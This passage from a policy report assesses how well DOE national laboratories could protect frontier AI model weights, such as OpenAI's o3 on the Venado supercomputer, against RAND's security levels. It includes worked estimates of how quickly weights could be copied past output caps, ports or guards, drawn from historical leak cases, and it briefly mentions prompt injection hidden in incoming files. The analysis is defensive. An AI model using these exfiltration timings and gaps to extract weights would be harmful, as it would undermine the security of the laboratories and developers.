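Fine-tuning a model on Restricted Data changes its weights, and language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Nobody can reliably find and remove the numbers in a model that encode the dimensions of a warhead, the way a reviewer can black out paragraphs of a report, so the laboratory would have to treat the whole file as Restricted Data. The company that supplied the model could not take the new version back, and only employees with the right clearance and a need-to-know could work on it.

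Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small add-on file called an adapter. This would separate the company's property from the government's secrets, but a small file is easier to steal. If the adapter for a 1 TB model were 1 percent of the model's size, it would be 10 GB, and a thief could transfer it out in about six days at RAND's SL5 cap of 50 GB a month. The thief would also need the original model, but might steal that from the company.

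A model that the government trains, or pays someone to train, meets the ownership test but isn't automatically classified. For example, a laboratory could train one on published chemistry papers and give it away. But NNSA wants models that can answer questions about its own work. Sandia's Siva Rajamanickam, who led the three weapons laboratories' joint prototype, says commercial language models often do badly on such questions. Si Hammond, an NNSA program director also quoted by Homeland Security Newswire, expects to need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data. In a fact sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) proposes using its experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class" models.

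Such a model would be much simpler for DOE to secure than a commercial one, because every copy could stay inside the government.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

The best-documented example of a commercial frontier model on a DOE classified system is at Los Alamos. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories under which it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer, for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Los Alamos said the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

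The exact date of that move is uncertain. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published on May 8, described it as under way. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was running OpenAI's o3 model. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) is nearly identical to that announcement but refers only to OpenAI's latest "o-series" models. Planned uses included research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

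Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited the laboratory in January 2026, dates Venado's move to the classified network to August 2025. His Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that the weights arrived that May and that scientists at first used the system for a wide range of research. If his dates are right, o3 was on Venado for about three months before the move. Keating says the laboratory's computers are cut off from the internet, but he doesn't describe the protections on Venado during those months. The move may also have happened in stages, which would reconcile the dates.

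The announcements from OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA describe the laboratory running the model, not retraining it, so Venado appears to run an unchanged commercial model on a classified network. In the Vox article, however, Keating describes the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI that can help the laboratory maintain its weapons. He doesn't say that anyone used them to fine-tune o3. If someone did, that version would very likely be Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not treat it as another copy of its product.

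### Delivery, keys and custody

According to Keating, OpenAI's representatives brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. He wasn't there at the time and doesn't name a source, but the account is plausible, since carrying drives by hand avoids sending the weights over a network where someone could intercept them.

Armed guards make robbery harder, but if a robbery succeeds, encryption makes the drive useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. The key should therefore travel separately, or the laboratory should generate it in a device that never releases it. Keating doesn't mention encryption, and neither do the three organizations in their announcements. Los Alamos would also have had to check the drives for malicious code, because it was connecting outside equipment to one of its own supercomputers.

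A company that already met RAND's SL5 benchmark would have had difficulty making the delivery. Under the benchmark's monthly cap on data removed and its storage limit per device, moving a 1 TB model off an isolated network would take 20 months and 100 devices. These limits are meant to stop thieves, but they would also prevent the company from handing its newest model to the government in an emergency. The company would need an exception for such transfers, with separate approvals and guards, and a thief might try to exploit the exception.

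If Los Alamos alone holds the keys after delivery, it can keep the model running without OpenAI, but OpenAI has to trust the laboratory's administrators not to make another copy. If OpenAI holds them, it can refuse to unlock the model. However, it can't unlock the model remotely on an isolated network, so a cleared employee or a device on the premises would have to supply the key each time the system restarted. The key could also be split so that both organizations were needed to start the model. This would offer the best protection against a dishonest employee at either one, but scientists might be unable to use the model if an employee needed to start it was absent.

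Even a good arrangement for managing encryption keys mainly protects stored weights. While the model is running, an administrator who controls the machine may be able to read the weights, unless the laboratory has the kind of protected hardware that RAND and the SL5 Task Force want.

OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA did not say in their announcements who holds the keys, who may copy the weights or whether OpenAI can inspect the system. They also did not say what happens to the weights when the agreement ends or who pays if someone steals them. OpenAI did say that researchers with security clearances would consult on safety and that there would be a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, which gives the company some role in how the laboratories use its model.

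OpenAI's later agreement with the Department of Defense seems to give the company a larger role in operations. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that OpenAI's models would run only on cloud networks and that its engineers would work alongside government staff on classified projects. The cloud provider's administrators may also be able to access the weights, so a company would need to know who they are and what clearances they hold. NNSA will face the same questions if it puts a commercial model on its new Secret Restricted Data cloud.

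### The company's other copies

Los Alamos can protect only its own copy of o3's weights. In 2025 OpenAI was also selling the public access to o3, which meant keeping copies on servers that took requests over the internet. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights could try to steal them from one of those servers if that server was easier to break into than the nuclear weapons laboratory.

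Giving DOE a copy of an unchanged commercial model can't make the weights safer than they already were. Good security at the laboratory only limits how much risk the extra copy adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights from the company and an independent 1 percent chance of stealing them from DOE. Its chance of getting them from at least one is 20.8 percent. If DOE made its copy impossible to steal, that chance would fall only to 20 percent, the same as if DOE had never received a copy.

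The classified network still benefits the laboratory by keeping prompts about weapons, and the answers to them, away from OpenAI and the internet. This was probably a more important reason for moving Venado than protecting o3, since scientists could not otherwise have used the machine for classified work.

DOE's protections would help the weights themselves much more if DOE's copy contained something the others lacked, such as the results of fine-tuning on weapons data, or if the company had no other copies. A company could, for example, train a model in a DOE facility and leave all the weights there. It would then have to move its research into the facility and stop selling the model online, and researchers who could not get clearances would lose access.

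The government could try to bring every copy under the same protection by buying the model outright or paying for its training. It would then meet the ownership test, and an official could classify the weights wherever they were. But it would have to do this before the company sold or released the model widely, because classifying the weights wouldn't retrieve copies other people already had.

### The Genesis Mission and rules made in 2026

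DOE's cooperation with AI companies has grown since the Venado agreement. In November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The order requires the secretary of energy to run the program's computing platform under applicable rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. It also calls for strict, uniform cybersecurity standards for outside partners that use the program's data, models and computers. These terms mostly protect what the government shares with companies. They don't require a company to protect the weights on its own servers at a particular level.

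OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding in December 2025 covering work on the mission. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the memorandum as a framework for sharing information and discussing projects, with later agreements to set the terms of each project. Those agreements would presumably include any rules on who holds a model's weights.

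Relations between the government and a company can also change quickly. In early 2026, according to The Decoder, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of US citizens or autonomous lethal weapons. If a laboratory had held Anthropic's weights on an isolated network then, someone would have had to decide whether to return, keep or destroy them. A custody agreement should settle this in advance.

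The government has also restricted models without classifying them. *Too hot to handle* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze News, reports that in June the government limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and that Anthropic temporarily disabled a model as a result. The article doesn't give the legal basis for the directive. It also cites an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in sensitive government computer systems during a test. A model with that ability is clearly a matter of national security, but it was a company's product, and the government dealt with it by controlling access.

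The same article describes a June executive order on AI and cybersecurity that covers the "regulation and classification" of frontier models. "Classification" here may mean sorting models by capability rather than declaring them secret.

The government can also use export controls to restrict weights it does not own. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, with security conditions on some of those exports. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Even if enforced, the rule would not have required companies to protect weights in the United States from theft to the standard of a classified laboratory, and it would have had no effect on weights that developers had already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls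 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks from published models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The June 2026 presidential memorandum on securing advanced models comes closest to extending the government's protection to a company's own copies, but it covers only companies that volunteer. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House and AI companies were developing secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc." If any of those measures cover the custody of weights, outsiders could not compare them with RAND's levels.

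## Matching DOE environments to the levels, measure by measure

DOE's published rules are most detailed on people and buildings, and least detailed on what an authorized user may do with a very large file. RAND's lists for SL3 to SL5 cover both subjects, so DOE's rules match them unevenly. The table compares four kinds of DOE environment with the main measures. It leaves out controlled unclassified systems, which follow the same cybersecurity order as open ones.

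"Required" means a published rule, named in the cell, mandates the measure. "Common practice" means laboratories normally take the measure, though no public rule mandates it in that form. "Possible" means the rules let the laboratory and its authorizing official decide. "Absent" means the measure is not feasible for now because of the environment's normal use or the hardware on sale. "Not public" means the answer depends on a restricted rule or an unpublished site plan.

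A special access program works inside one of the other classified environments and keeps that environment's protections. DOE's order on these programs is restricted, so outsiders can't fill in much of the last column.

| Measure and the level where it starts | Open science | Secret Restricted Data | TS/SCI | Special access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: no connection to outside networks (SL5) | Absent | Common practice | Common practice | Common practice |
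| Output limits: hardware cap (SL4); 50 GB a month in total (SL5) | Absent | Possible | Possible | Not public |
| Interfaces: most users get no readable copy (SL3) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Not public |
| Interfaces: single-purpose hardware at every connection (SL4) | Absent | Possible | Possible | Not public |
| Physical security: controlled entry to the machines (SL3) | Common practice | Required (Order 470.7) | Required (ICD 705) | Required (Order 470.7) |
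| Physical security: several armed guards, and nobody works alone (SL5) | Absent | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Emissions: basic precautions (SL4); the TS/SCI standard (SL5) | Absent | Not public (Order 470.6) | Required (ICD 705) | Required (Order 470.7) |
| Personnel: thorough vetting (SL3) | Possible | Required (Q authorization) | Required (Top Secret clearance) | Required (clearance and access list) |
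| Personnel: limits on how many people have each kind of access (SL3) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Personnel: reliability program for people with direct access (SL4) | Absent | Possible (Human Reliability Program) | Possible (Human Reliability Program) | Not public |
| Hardware supply: review of suppliers (SL3) | Required (Order 205.1D) | Required (Order 205.1D) | Required (Order 205.1D) | Required (Order 205.1D) |
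| Hardware supply: source audit (SL4); formal verification of key parts (SL5) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not public |
| Software supply: critical updates within seven days (SL3) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Not public |
| Software supply: only approved programs run (SL4) | Absent | Possible | Possible | Not public |
| Testing: attack by an elite outside team with an employee's credentials (SL3) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Not public |
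| Independent layers: two (SL3), four (SL4) or eight (SL5) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Not public |

Every measure marked "Required" concerns suppliers, vetting, entry or emissions. The published rules leave nearly all decisions about handling the weights to the laboratory. A measure marked "Possible" may therefore have been in place for years at one laboratory and never considered at another.

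### How laboratories run a classified supercomputer

The laboratories don't publish the configurations of their classified machines, but they buy them from the same manufacturers as their open ones and run them in much the same way. NIST's 2024 security guide for high-performance computing, SP 800-223, divides such a system into four zones. Users log in and transfer files through an access zone. Administrators install software and schedule jobs from a management zone. Calculations run in a third zone, on servers called compute nodes that are joined by a very fast network. The fourth zone holds the data, usually on a parallel file system that spreads each file over many disks so that thousands of nodes can read it at once.

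To run a model the ordinary way, a scientist puts the weights in a directory on that file system, writes a short script and asks the scheduler for nodes. The program runs under the scientist's account, so that account needs permission to read the weights. Colleagues in the same project group often have that permission too. If the storage can move 100 GB a second, any of them can copy a 1 TB model in ten seconds. The copying might not look odd, because people use these machines to write enormous files.

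An administrator with full control of the system can read any file, act as any user and change the software that every node loads at startup. Ordinary disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because a running system decrypts files for any account with permission. To protect the weights from an administrator, the laboratory would have to store the decryption key somewhere the administrator doesn't control.

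NIST's guide deals with part of this by recommending that laboratories separate the management zone from ordinary users and clean compute nodes between jobs, so that one user's data doesn't remain in memory when the next user's program starts. In 2025 NIST also issued a draft overlay, SP 800-234, which adapts about 60 security controls to these machines. The overlay builds on NIST's baseline for systems with a moderate impact rating, and a weapons cluster would normally start from a stricter set, so the overlay is probably more useful to a classified laboratory as advice on fitting controls to a cluster than as a standard to meet. Both documents are meant to protect users' data from outsiders and other users, whereas RAND also wants to keep the weights from the people who use them.

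Large machines need constant repair, and the manufacturer's cleared employees commonly help. Updates usually wait for a planned outage, because taking thousands of nodes out of service interrupts everyone's work. The processors are commercial products. Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer built for classified weapons simulations, uses AMD chips, and Mission at Los Alamos will use NVIDIA's. The operating system is also mostly commercial. Many clusters at the three weapons laboratories run the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack, which the laboratories maintain together and base on Red Hat's version of Linux.

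### Where DOE already does what RAND asks

DOE's case is strongest on personnel security. Its continuous vetting monitors criminal and financial records, while SL3 includes extensive screening every six months. RAND's screening might include an interview, which an automated check does not, but few companies could match the investigation for a Q clearance. DOE's monitoring of classified systems, which can record keystrokes and screens, also goes further than anything RAND specifies for employees' computers at SL3.

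A TS/SCI room meets the SL5 item on TS/SCI protection by definition. It has alarms, and Thiergart and colleagues report that ICD 705 requires guards to arrive within 5 minutes if staff leave classified material outside safes, and within 15 minutes if they lock it away. A machine room full of running disks probably falls under the 5-minute rule.

Such a room may still lack the shielded racks in the draft SL5 standard. In other ways the draft may be less strict, because Thiergart and colleagues would let a company apply only part of ICD 705. How much it applies would depend on whether it fears only theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, theft of research ideas and misbehavior by the model. A laboratory that holds another organization's finished model might need less soundproofing than one that develops new training methods.

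DOE's classified environments match the isolation measure more in practice than in their written rules. Department of Energy Order 205.1D requires sites to have processes for written agreements when they connect one system to another, so it allows for some connections. Laboratories still keep classified machines off the internet, but they link them to each other, which lets scientists at Livermore and Sandia share Venado with Los Alamos. SL5 is stricter and calls for nearly all work to be done in person.

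Order 205.1D partly matches the proposed security levels on suppliers. It requires inventories of hardware and software, and a supply chain program that brings together procurement, cybersecurity, legal and operations staff. These would help a laboratory meet SL3, which requires a company to buy from suppliers it has reviewed. The order doesn't set a level of scrutiny for chip manufacturers, and the appropriate level may depend on how many manufacturers sell a chip the laboratory can use.

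### Readable copies

Nobody can use a classified document without reading it, so protecting one means deciding who may read it. A scientist can use a model without seeing its weights, but DOE's need-to-know rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of access. Under ordinary cluster practice, a scientist whose job requires the model gets the whole weight file.

That arrangement does not meet even SL2, which does not allow the weights to become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system." SL3 adds that the machines holding the weights must not run less secure workloads. That requirement is hard to meet on a supercomputer whose scheduler reassigns the same nodes to a different group every few hours.

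The laboratory can fix this by assigning the weights to a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The program loads the model on its own nodes and exchanges only text with users, and scientists' accounts have no permission to open the weights file. This takes engineering work but no new kind of hardware. Los Alamos may already run o3 this way on Venado, though it hasn't specified this in its announcements.

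RAND also lets engineers work directly with weights on an isolated network, which resembles a classified cluster, but the exception is narrow. No storage device may enter or leave the room, and on a network that joins three laboratories, "the room" would have to include every office with a terminal. Administrators of the cluster, its storage and its backups who can open the files also count toward RAND's limits of 50 people with direct access and 20 who can make copies. A laboratory could therefore use up much of its allowance before it admits any scientists.

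Manufacturers' technicians are a further problem at SL4, where third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected setup around them. Technicians with Q clearances are still third parties because they work for another company. The laboratory would have to train its own staff to make the repairs, or remove the weights from a section of the machine before a technician arrives. The laboratory itself isn't a forbidden third party, since RAND's scheme expressly covers a model that a separate organization runs on its own premises.

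### Where to put the output limit

A cap on output is among the cheaper measures on the list, because a slow cable would provide much of the limit. But the laboratory has to decide which systems the cap applies to.

If the boundary surrounds the whole classified network that the three weapons laboratories share, answers can travel freely between sites, and only data that leaves the network counts toward the 50 GB a month. But every office and server inside the boundary would need SL5 protection, because a thief could move the weights to the weakest of them without using any of the allowance.

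If the boundary for the cap is drawn around only the machine that runs the model, every answer sent to a scientist counts toward the cap, but text takes up little space. If 500 scientists each received 100,000 characters a day for 22 working days, the total would be about 1.1 GB a month. That fits within SL5's cap, and also within the 50 GB a year that RAND's example for SL4 would allow for a 1 TB model. The output of ordinary simulations would not fit, because a single saved state of a large simulation can take up terabytes, and analysts need to move it off the machine.

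A laboratory can't sensibly cap the output of a supercomputer that also runs simulations, but it could cap the output of a separate section with its own nodes, storage and network link, used only for the model. Such a section would resemble the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard. It would also help with several other measures, because a small section needs fewer administrators and less software than the full machine.

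SL4's single-purpose hardware for each connection should be a familiar idea to DOE's engineers, who already use special devices to pass data between networks. They would still have to design or buy a device that accepts requests to a language model and rejects everything else.

### Chips and software

SL4 requires an audit of the source code behind all the hardware in the devices. No public evidence suggests that a DOE laboratory has done this for a commercial AI chip. A laboratory can make the audit a condition of a contract, but the designs have to come from the manufacturer.

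El Capitan's design suits weapons simulation but can be awkward for protecting weights. Its AMD processors put CPU and GPU cores in one package with shared memory, which makes programming easier and saves time moving data. The draft SL5 standard, however, calls for AI accelerators to block the CPU from accessing their memory.

The hardware item at SL5 may be easier for DOE than the one at SL4. SL5 requires mathematical proof only for the components most critical to the weights' security, and one of these could be a small gateway device. Sandia's own chip plant, which makes radiation-resistant circuits for nuclear weapons, couldn't build a competitive AI accelerator, but it could plausibly build a gateway device from a design that Sandia's engineers had verified.

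At SL4, only approved applications may run on machines with access to the weights. NIST's baselines for moderate and high ratings already include a control of this kind, so a classified cluster's initial set of controls may well include it. But the control conflicts with normal scientific work, because scientists write and compile new programs every day. A laboratory can tailor the control to let them do so, for instance by approving the compiler and accepting whatever it produces. That is reasonable for physics, but it would defeat RAND's purpose, since a user could compile a program that copies the weights.

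Restricting software is far more practical on a section that only answers questions. It still needs an operating system, accelerator drivers and a program to run the model, all of which the laboratory would have to review. New data needs checking too. Thiergart and colleagues want a company to hold everything from outside in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model, and to have people review what the software flags. They concede that current screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. DOE checks incoming files for malicious code, but a document that passes a virus scan could still contain instructions aimed at the laboratory's language model.

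Patching is a less obvious gap. SL3 requires organizations to install critical security updates, including firmware updates, on production systems within seven days. Order 205.1D lets each DOE element set its own deadline. On an isolated cluster, someone has to carry the update in, check it and find a time to restart the nodes, so a laboratory that isolates its cluster as SL5 requires may miss SL3's deadline.

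### Counting independent layers

Under RAND's definition, each security layer must keep the weights safe even after every other layer has failed completely. A classified building's fence, guarded entrance, locked machine room and network cut off from the internet therefore don't count as four layers. A fence doesn't stop an intruder who comes in over the network, nor does network isolation stop a burglar who has reached the machine room.

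ICD 705 uses a looser concept called security in depth. According to Thiergart and colleagues, fences and controlled areas around a secure room raise the chance that guards detect an intruder before he reaches it. This is useful, but it doesn't make the layers independent.

Taken literally, the definition may be impossible to meet, since almost no single measure would stop every method of theft. It is more practical to count the layers along each route. Against theft over the network, a separate AI section might have isolation, a hardware cap on output and encryption whose key stays inside the processor. Against theft of a disk, it might have guards and searches at the exit, plus the same encryption. A flaw in the manufacturer's implementation of that encryption would therefore remove a layer from both routes. The laboratory should rate itself by its weakest route. By this count, two layers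 look achievable, four would be hard without better accelerators, and eight would take a good deal of invention.

### An SL5 measure beside an SL3 failure

RAND ordered its measures by the strength of the attacker, so the order is a poor guide to which ones a given organization will find hard. A start-up can adopt a text-only interface in weeks but might never get armed guards. A weapons laboratory hired guards decades ago for other reasons, but its scientists expect to open their own files, so it may find a text-only interface harder to adopt.

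The levels are cumulative, so a TS/SCI cluster can have the building and much of the isolation required for SL5 but still fail SL3, and therefore SL4 and SL5, because 200 people can read the weights.

Averaging the scores would be misleading because, as RAND points out, different kinds of attack are often separate paths to the weights, and extra spending on one "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another." RAND's example is a system with comprehensive security and a forgotten second copy of the weights somewhere less secure, which a thief could take instead.

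Even when the alarm in a TS/SCI room meets the government's strictest standard, a thief has enough time to copy the weights if they are unencrypted and a port is open. Guards must arrive within five minutes. In that time, a fast portable drive writing about 2 GB a second can store 600 GB, more than twice the size of a 250 GB compressed copy of a 1 TB model. The guards may still catch the thief on the way out, but blocking the port or encrypting the weights would do more good than a faster response.

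Some gaps matter less than others. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which mattered most, so there is no reliable way to weight the measures in a combined score. For each unmet measure, the safest approach is to ask which route of attack it was meant to block and what else blocks that route.

### Ratings

Each rating below is the highest level that the environment meets in full. The ratings are judgments based on public rules and normal practice, and an individual system could do better or worse. They assume that the laboratory installs software updates within a month, as SL1 requires even for systems that are hard to take out of service.

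| Environment | On an ordinary shared machine | After changes the laboratory could make itself | What then blocks the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open science | SL1 | SL2 | Outside users without thorough vetting |
| Secret Restricted Data | SL1 | SL3 | Unaudited chips, a large software stack and too few independent layers |
| TS/SCI | SL1 | SL3 | The same, although the building already meets an SL5 item |
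| Special access | SL1, unless the program's own rules add more | SL3 | Probably the same, with a shorter access list |

One practice limits a classified laboratory to SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs: it keeps weights as ordinary files that users can copy, which breaks an SL2 rule. The rating does not mean that an amateur could steal from Los Alamos. RAND says that an organization may reach a level's goals in a slightly different way, and that the lists are most useful for spotting one that consistently falls short. A classified laboratory consistently falls short on the handling of weights, but hardly at all on physical and personnel security.

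A laboratory could bring a classified system up to SL3 with a handful of changes:

- Move the weights to dedicated servers and give most users only a text interface.
- Keep direct access and copying within RAND's limits, with administrators included.
- Install critical updates within seven days.
- Hire an elite outside team with the necessary clearances, and give it an employee's credentials.
- Set up two independent layers on every route and test each one alone.

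Some smaller questions would also remain. SL2 includes a program for outsiders to report flaws, which DOE doesn't offer for classified systems, so invited testers would have to fill that role. SL2 also includes training the model to resist known attacks, which is the developer's job. SL3 calls for an organization to reach the "Advanced" stage of a federal maturity model for zero trust. Order 205.1D requires each DOE element to update a zero trust plan every year but doesn't specify which stage to reach.

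To reach SL4, the laboratory would need the separate AI section with its hardware cap, simple gateways and short list of approved programs. It could build most of that with its own staff and budget. It would also need a reliability program for people with direct access, and DOE's Human Reliability Program is an existing model. Finally, it would need audited accelerators, which depend on the manufacturers. That dependence is the main reason to expect a DOE system to stop at SL3 for now, even with many SL4 and SL5 measures in place.

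RAND generally advises organizations to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but it advises those that need to move up several levels within a few years to start early on whatever takes longest. For DOE, this would mean fixing file permissions now while negotiating with chip manufacturers about machines it will buy later.

### Mappings that others have published

No published document appears to match DOE's environments with RAND's levels. The *SL5 Control Catalog* comes closest, but it starts from rules for Secret cloud services, so it covers neither Restricted Data nor the way DOE laboratories run their clusters. Like the table here, it treats existing rules for classified systems as a base that needs additions. The catalog works control by control, so it will be more exact than the table once it is finished, but many of the gaps in the table come from how people use a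 machine and may not show up in a list of controls.

The Defense Department has its own guide, DoD (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. For each stage of an AI system's life, it links likely attacks to controls from CNSSI 1253, which also governs DOE's classified systems. It relies heavily on ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI that RAND also consulted. Unlike RAND, DoD doesn't sort the controls by the attacker's strength. The guide also doesn't distinguish between classification levels, except to require that systems for SCI follow existing policy. It leaves officials to choose the controls they consider appropriate and feasible.

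DOE could directly adopt the DoD guide's recommendation that system owners review the AI's output, at least at each reauthorization, and decide whether the system now needs a different impact rating. A model that began by summarizing published papers might, after fine-tuning and a few years of use, be answering questions that belong in a more restricted environment.

RAND's 2026 study of SL3 is probably the best place to start for a laboratory aiming at that level. Its controls come from the same NIST catalog that DOE uses, so the laboratory's security staff could check them against the plan they already keep for the cluster.

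## Whether the protections would stop a top-priority state operation

RAND defines SL5 by the attackers it stops, so a laboratory with every measure on the list would still fall short if states could usually get the weights anyway. Three short arguments about whether DOE can stop those states skip the comparison of measures. Each starts from something at least partly true, but none of the conclusions follows. The first is that DOE meets SL5 because SL5 asks for TS/SCI protection and DOE provides it. The second is that DOE can't meet SL5 because spies and insiders have got into classified systems before. The third is that DOE's classified systems must be secure because nobody is publicly known to have stolen data from one over a network.

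### "DOE already provides TS/SCI protection"

SL5 requires this protection, but only as one measure among many, and DOE's rules don't require it for a cluster that holds only Secret Restricted Data. At most, the argument shows that some DOE systems meet one SL5 requirement.

A theft from the CIA shows that a government-approved system can still be weak. In spring 2016 an employee copied data from a network where the agency developed hacking tools, and WikiLeaks later published some of it under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) puts the loss at between 180 GB and 34 TB. The range is wide because the agency had not monitored what users did on that network.

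The network held some of the CIA's most sensitive tools. Officials had certified and accredited it, and it met all the agency's requirements at the time, but users shared administrators' passwords and the agency had no effective controls on removable media. RAND restricts account sharing even at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, so the network arguably did not meet SL1.

DOE's current rules are better on one of these points because they require user monitoring on every national security system. The CIA task force also blamed a habit of letting the teams that ran such systems decide "how or if they will police themselves." DOE's authorizing officials are a check on that habit, but they can still accept a weakness as a tolerable risk.

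### Eight known cases

The table covers the best-known cases involving isolated networks, insiders, laboratory media and NNSA.

| Case | When it happened and came to light | Route | Amount taken | Classified or isolated system reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos weapons codes | 1993–1997; found in 1999 | A scientist copied files to tapes, most of them by way of an unclassified computer | About 806 MB | Yes |
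| Los Alamos documents | 2006; found the same year | A contract worker took home a flash drive and printouts | Hundreds of pages | Yes |
| Stuxnet, Iran | In circulation by 2007; found in 2010 | Malicious code, probably on portable drives | None known; the aim was sabotage | Yes, an isolated industrial network |
| Agent.btz, US military | 2008; found the same year | Malicious code on a flash drive | Unclear | Yes |
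| Edward Snowden, NSA | 2012–2013; public in June 2013 | A contractor's administrator copied files | About 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's count | Yes |
| Vault 7, CIA | Spring 2016; public in March 2017 | An employee copied files | 180 GB to 34 TB | Yes |
| SolarWinds, including NNSA | From March 2020; found in December | A tampered software update | Not public for NNSA | No, according to DOE |
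| SharePoint, including NNSA | July 2025; found within days | An unknown flaw in internet-facing servers | No classified data, as far as is known | Not as far as is known |

In five of the eight cases, an insider or malicious code reached a classified US system, and two of those systems were at Los Alamos. In each of the five, someone had authorized access or plugged in a drive, and none is known to have begun with an outsider breaking in over the internet.

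### "Classified systems have been breached before"

This argument's premise is true, but the systems that failed were not SL5 systems. Each case is better evidence about the measure that was missing or that people ignored than about SL5.

In four of the cases, authorized people took files out. At Los Alamos in the 1990s, weapons scientist Wen Ho Lee copied simulation codes and related data to tapes, some of which investigators never found. Lee said the tapes were backups and that he had thrown them away. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving them to another country, and they dropped 58 of the 59 counts when he pleaded guilty to the other.

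SL5's output cap would not have stopped him, because it allows 50 GB a month, about 60 times the 806 MB. Two other SL5 rules would have had a better chance. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and nobody may work on the system alone.

The same is true of the documents that police came across, on a flash drive and in printouts, while searching a home in a 2006 drug investigation. DOE's inspector general found that Los Alamos had not disabled some of the ports through which a worker could copy data from classified computers. SL5 requires ports to be physically disabled, which would have blocked the flash drive but not the printouts. If Snowden's documents averaged 100 KB, a 50 GB monthly cap would have let through 500,000 of them each month.

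The cap works much better for large files. At 50 GB a month, the CIA employee would have needed nearly four months to take 180 GB and more than 56 years to take 34 TB. Size may also make theft harder even without a cap. The CIA task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, partly because the folder was better protected and partly because several terabytes were "harder to export."

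That is encouraging for model weights, but 34 TB would hold 136 copies of a 1 TB model compressed to 250 GB each. If the true loss was anywhere near the upper estimate, the size of the data did not prevent its removal from a network where people could freely attach drives.

Slow discovery is a more serious problem for the cap, which works by giving the defender time to notice. Under the SL5 cap, a thief would need five months to take one compressed copy of 250 GB. The CIA took about a year to learn of its loss, long enough for 600 GB, or two compressed copies, to leave under the same cap. SL4's cap is slower, but it covers only network links, so it would not help against someone carrying drives. A laboratory relying on the SL5 cap therefore has to detect theft within five months, less than half the time the CIA took, or stop it at the review before each removal.

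Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs before any software does. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had seen worrying behavior before the arrest. The CIA had warning signs about one or more people with access but failed to act on those signs in combination. DOE's local working groups exist to combine such signs, though their value depends on whether managers then restrict access.

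### Malicious code on isolated networks

Agent.btz reached US military networks in 2008, after someone inserted an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that the military spent nearly 14 months removing it. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence service. Some people who worked on the cleanup doubted this because Agent.btz was a variant of an old worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category.

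If the doubters were right, the military's classified networks were breached by something much weaker than a state operation. Lynn said that before the breach "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," according to CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School. The general responsible for defending the networks asked for over a month how many computers were on them and could not find out.

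As far as anyone knows, the code could do little with its access. The classified networks had almost no connection to the internet, so it could not easily contact whoever had written it. But according to MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a public catalog of attack techniques, the code copied information about the infected computer and logs of its own activity to every flash drive plugged into it. That information could then get out, more slowly, if someone used the drive on a computer connected to the internet.

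The military could have contained Agent.btz by turning off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a drive, as RAND requires at SL4. Stuxnet was far harder to stop. It used several flaws unknown to Microsoft, and it altered the controllers of Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has confirmed this.

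Disabled ports would have hindered Stuxnet, but an isolated facility still has to bring in software and engineering files, and a capable state can try to infect them at the supplier. SL5 therefore sets strict limits on suppliers. These limits are among the hardest requirements to meet for a DOE laboratory that runs a commercial model on commercial chips.

These two cases are not unusual. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET that identified 17 families of malware from a 15-year period, all built to reach isolated networks through USB drives. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them, and many had operated for years before anyone noticed. Almost half ran automatically when a user inserted the drive, and almost half could receive commands and return results, which would let an outside operator direct the theft in stages.

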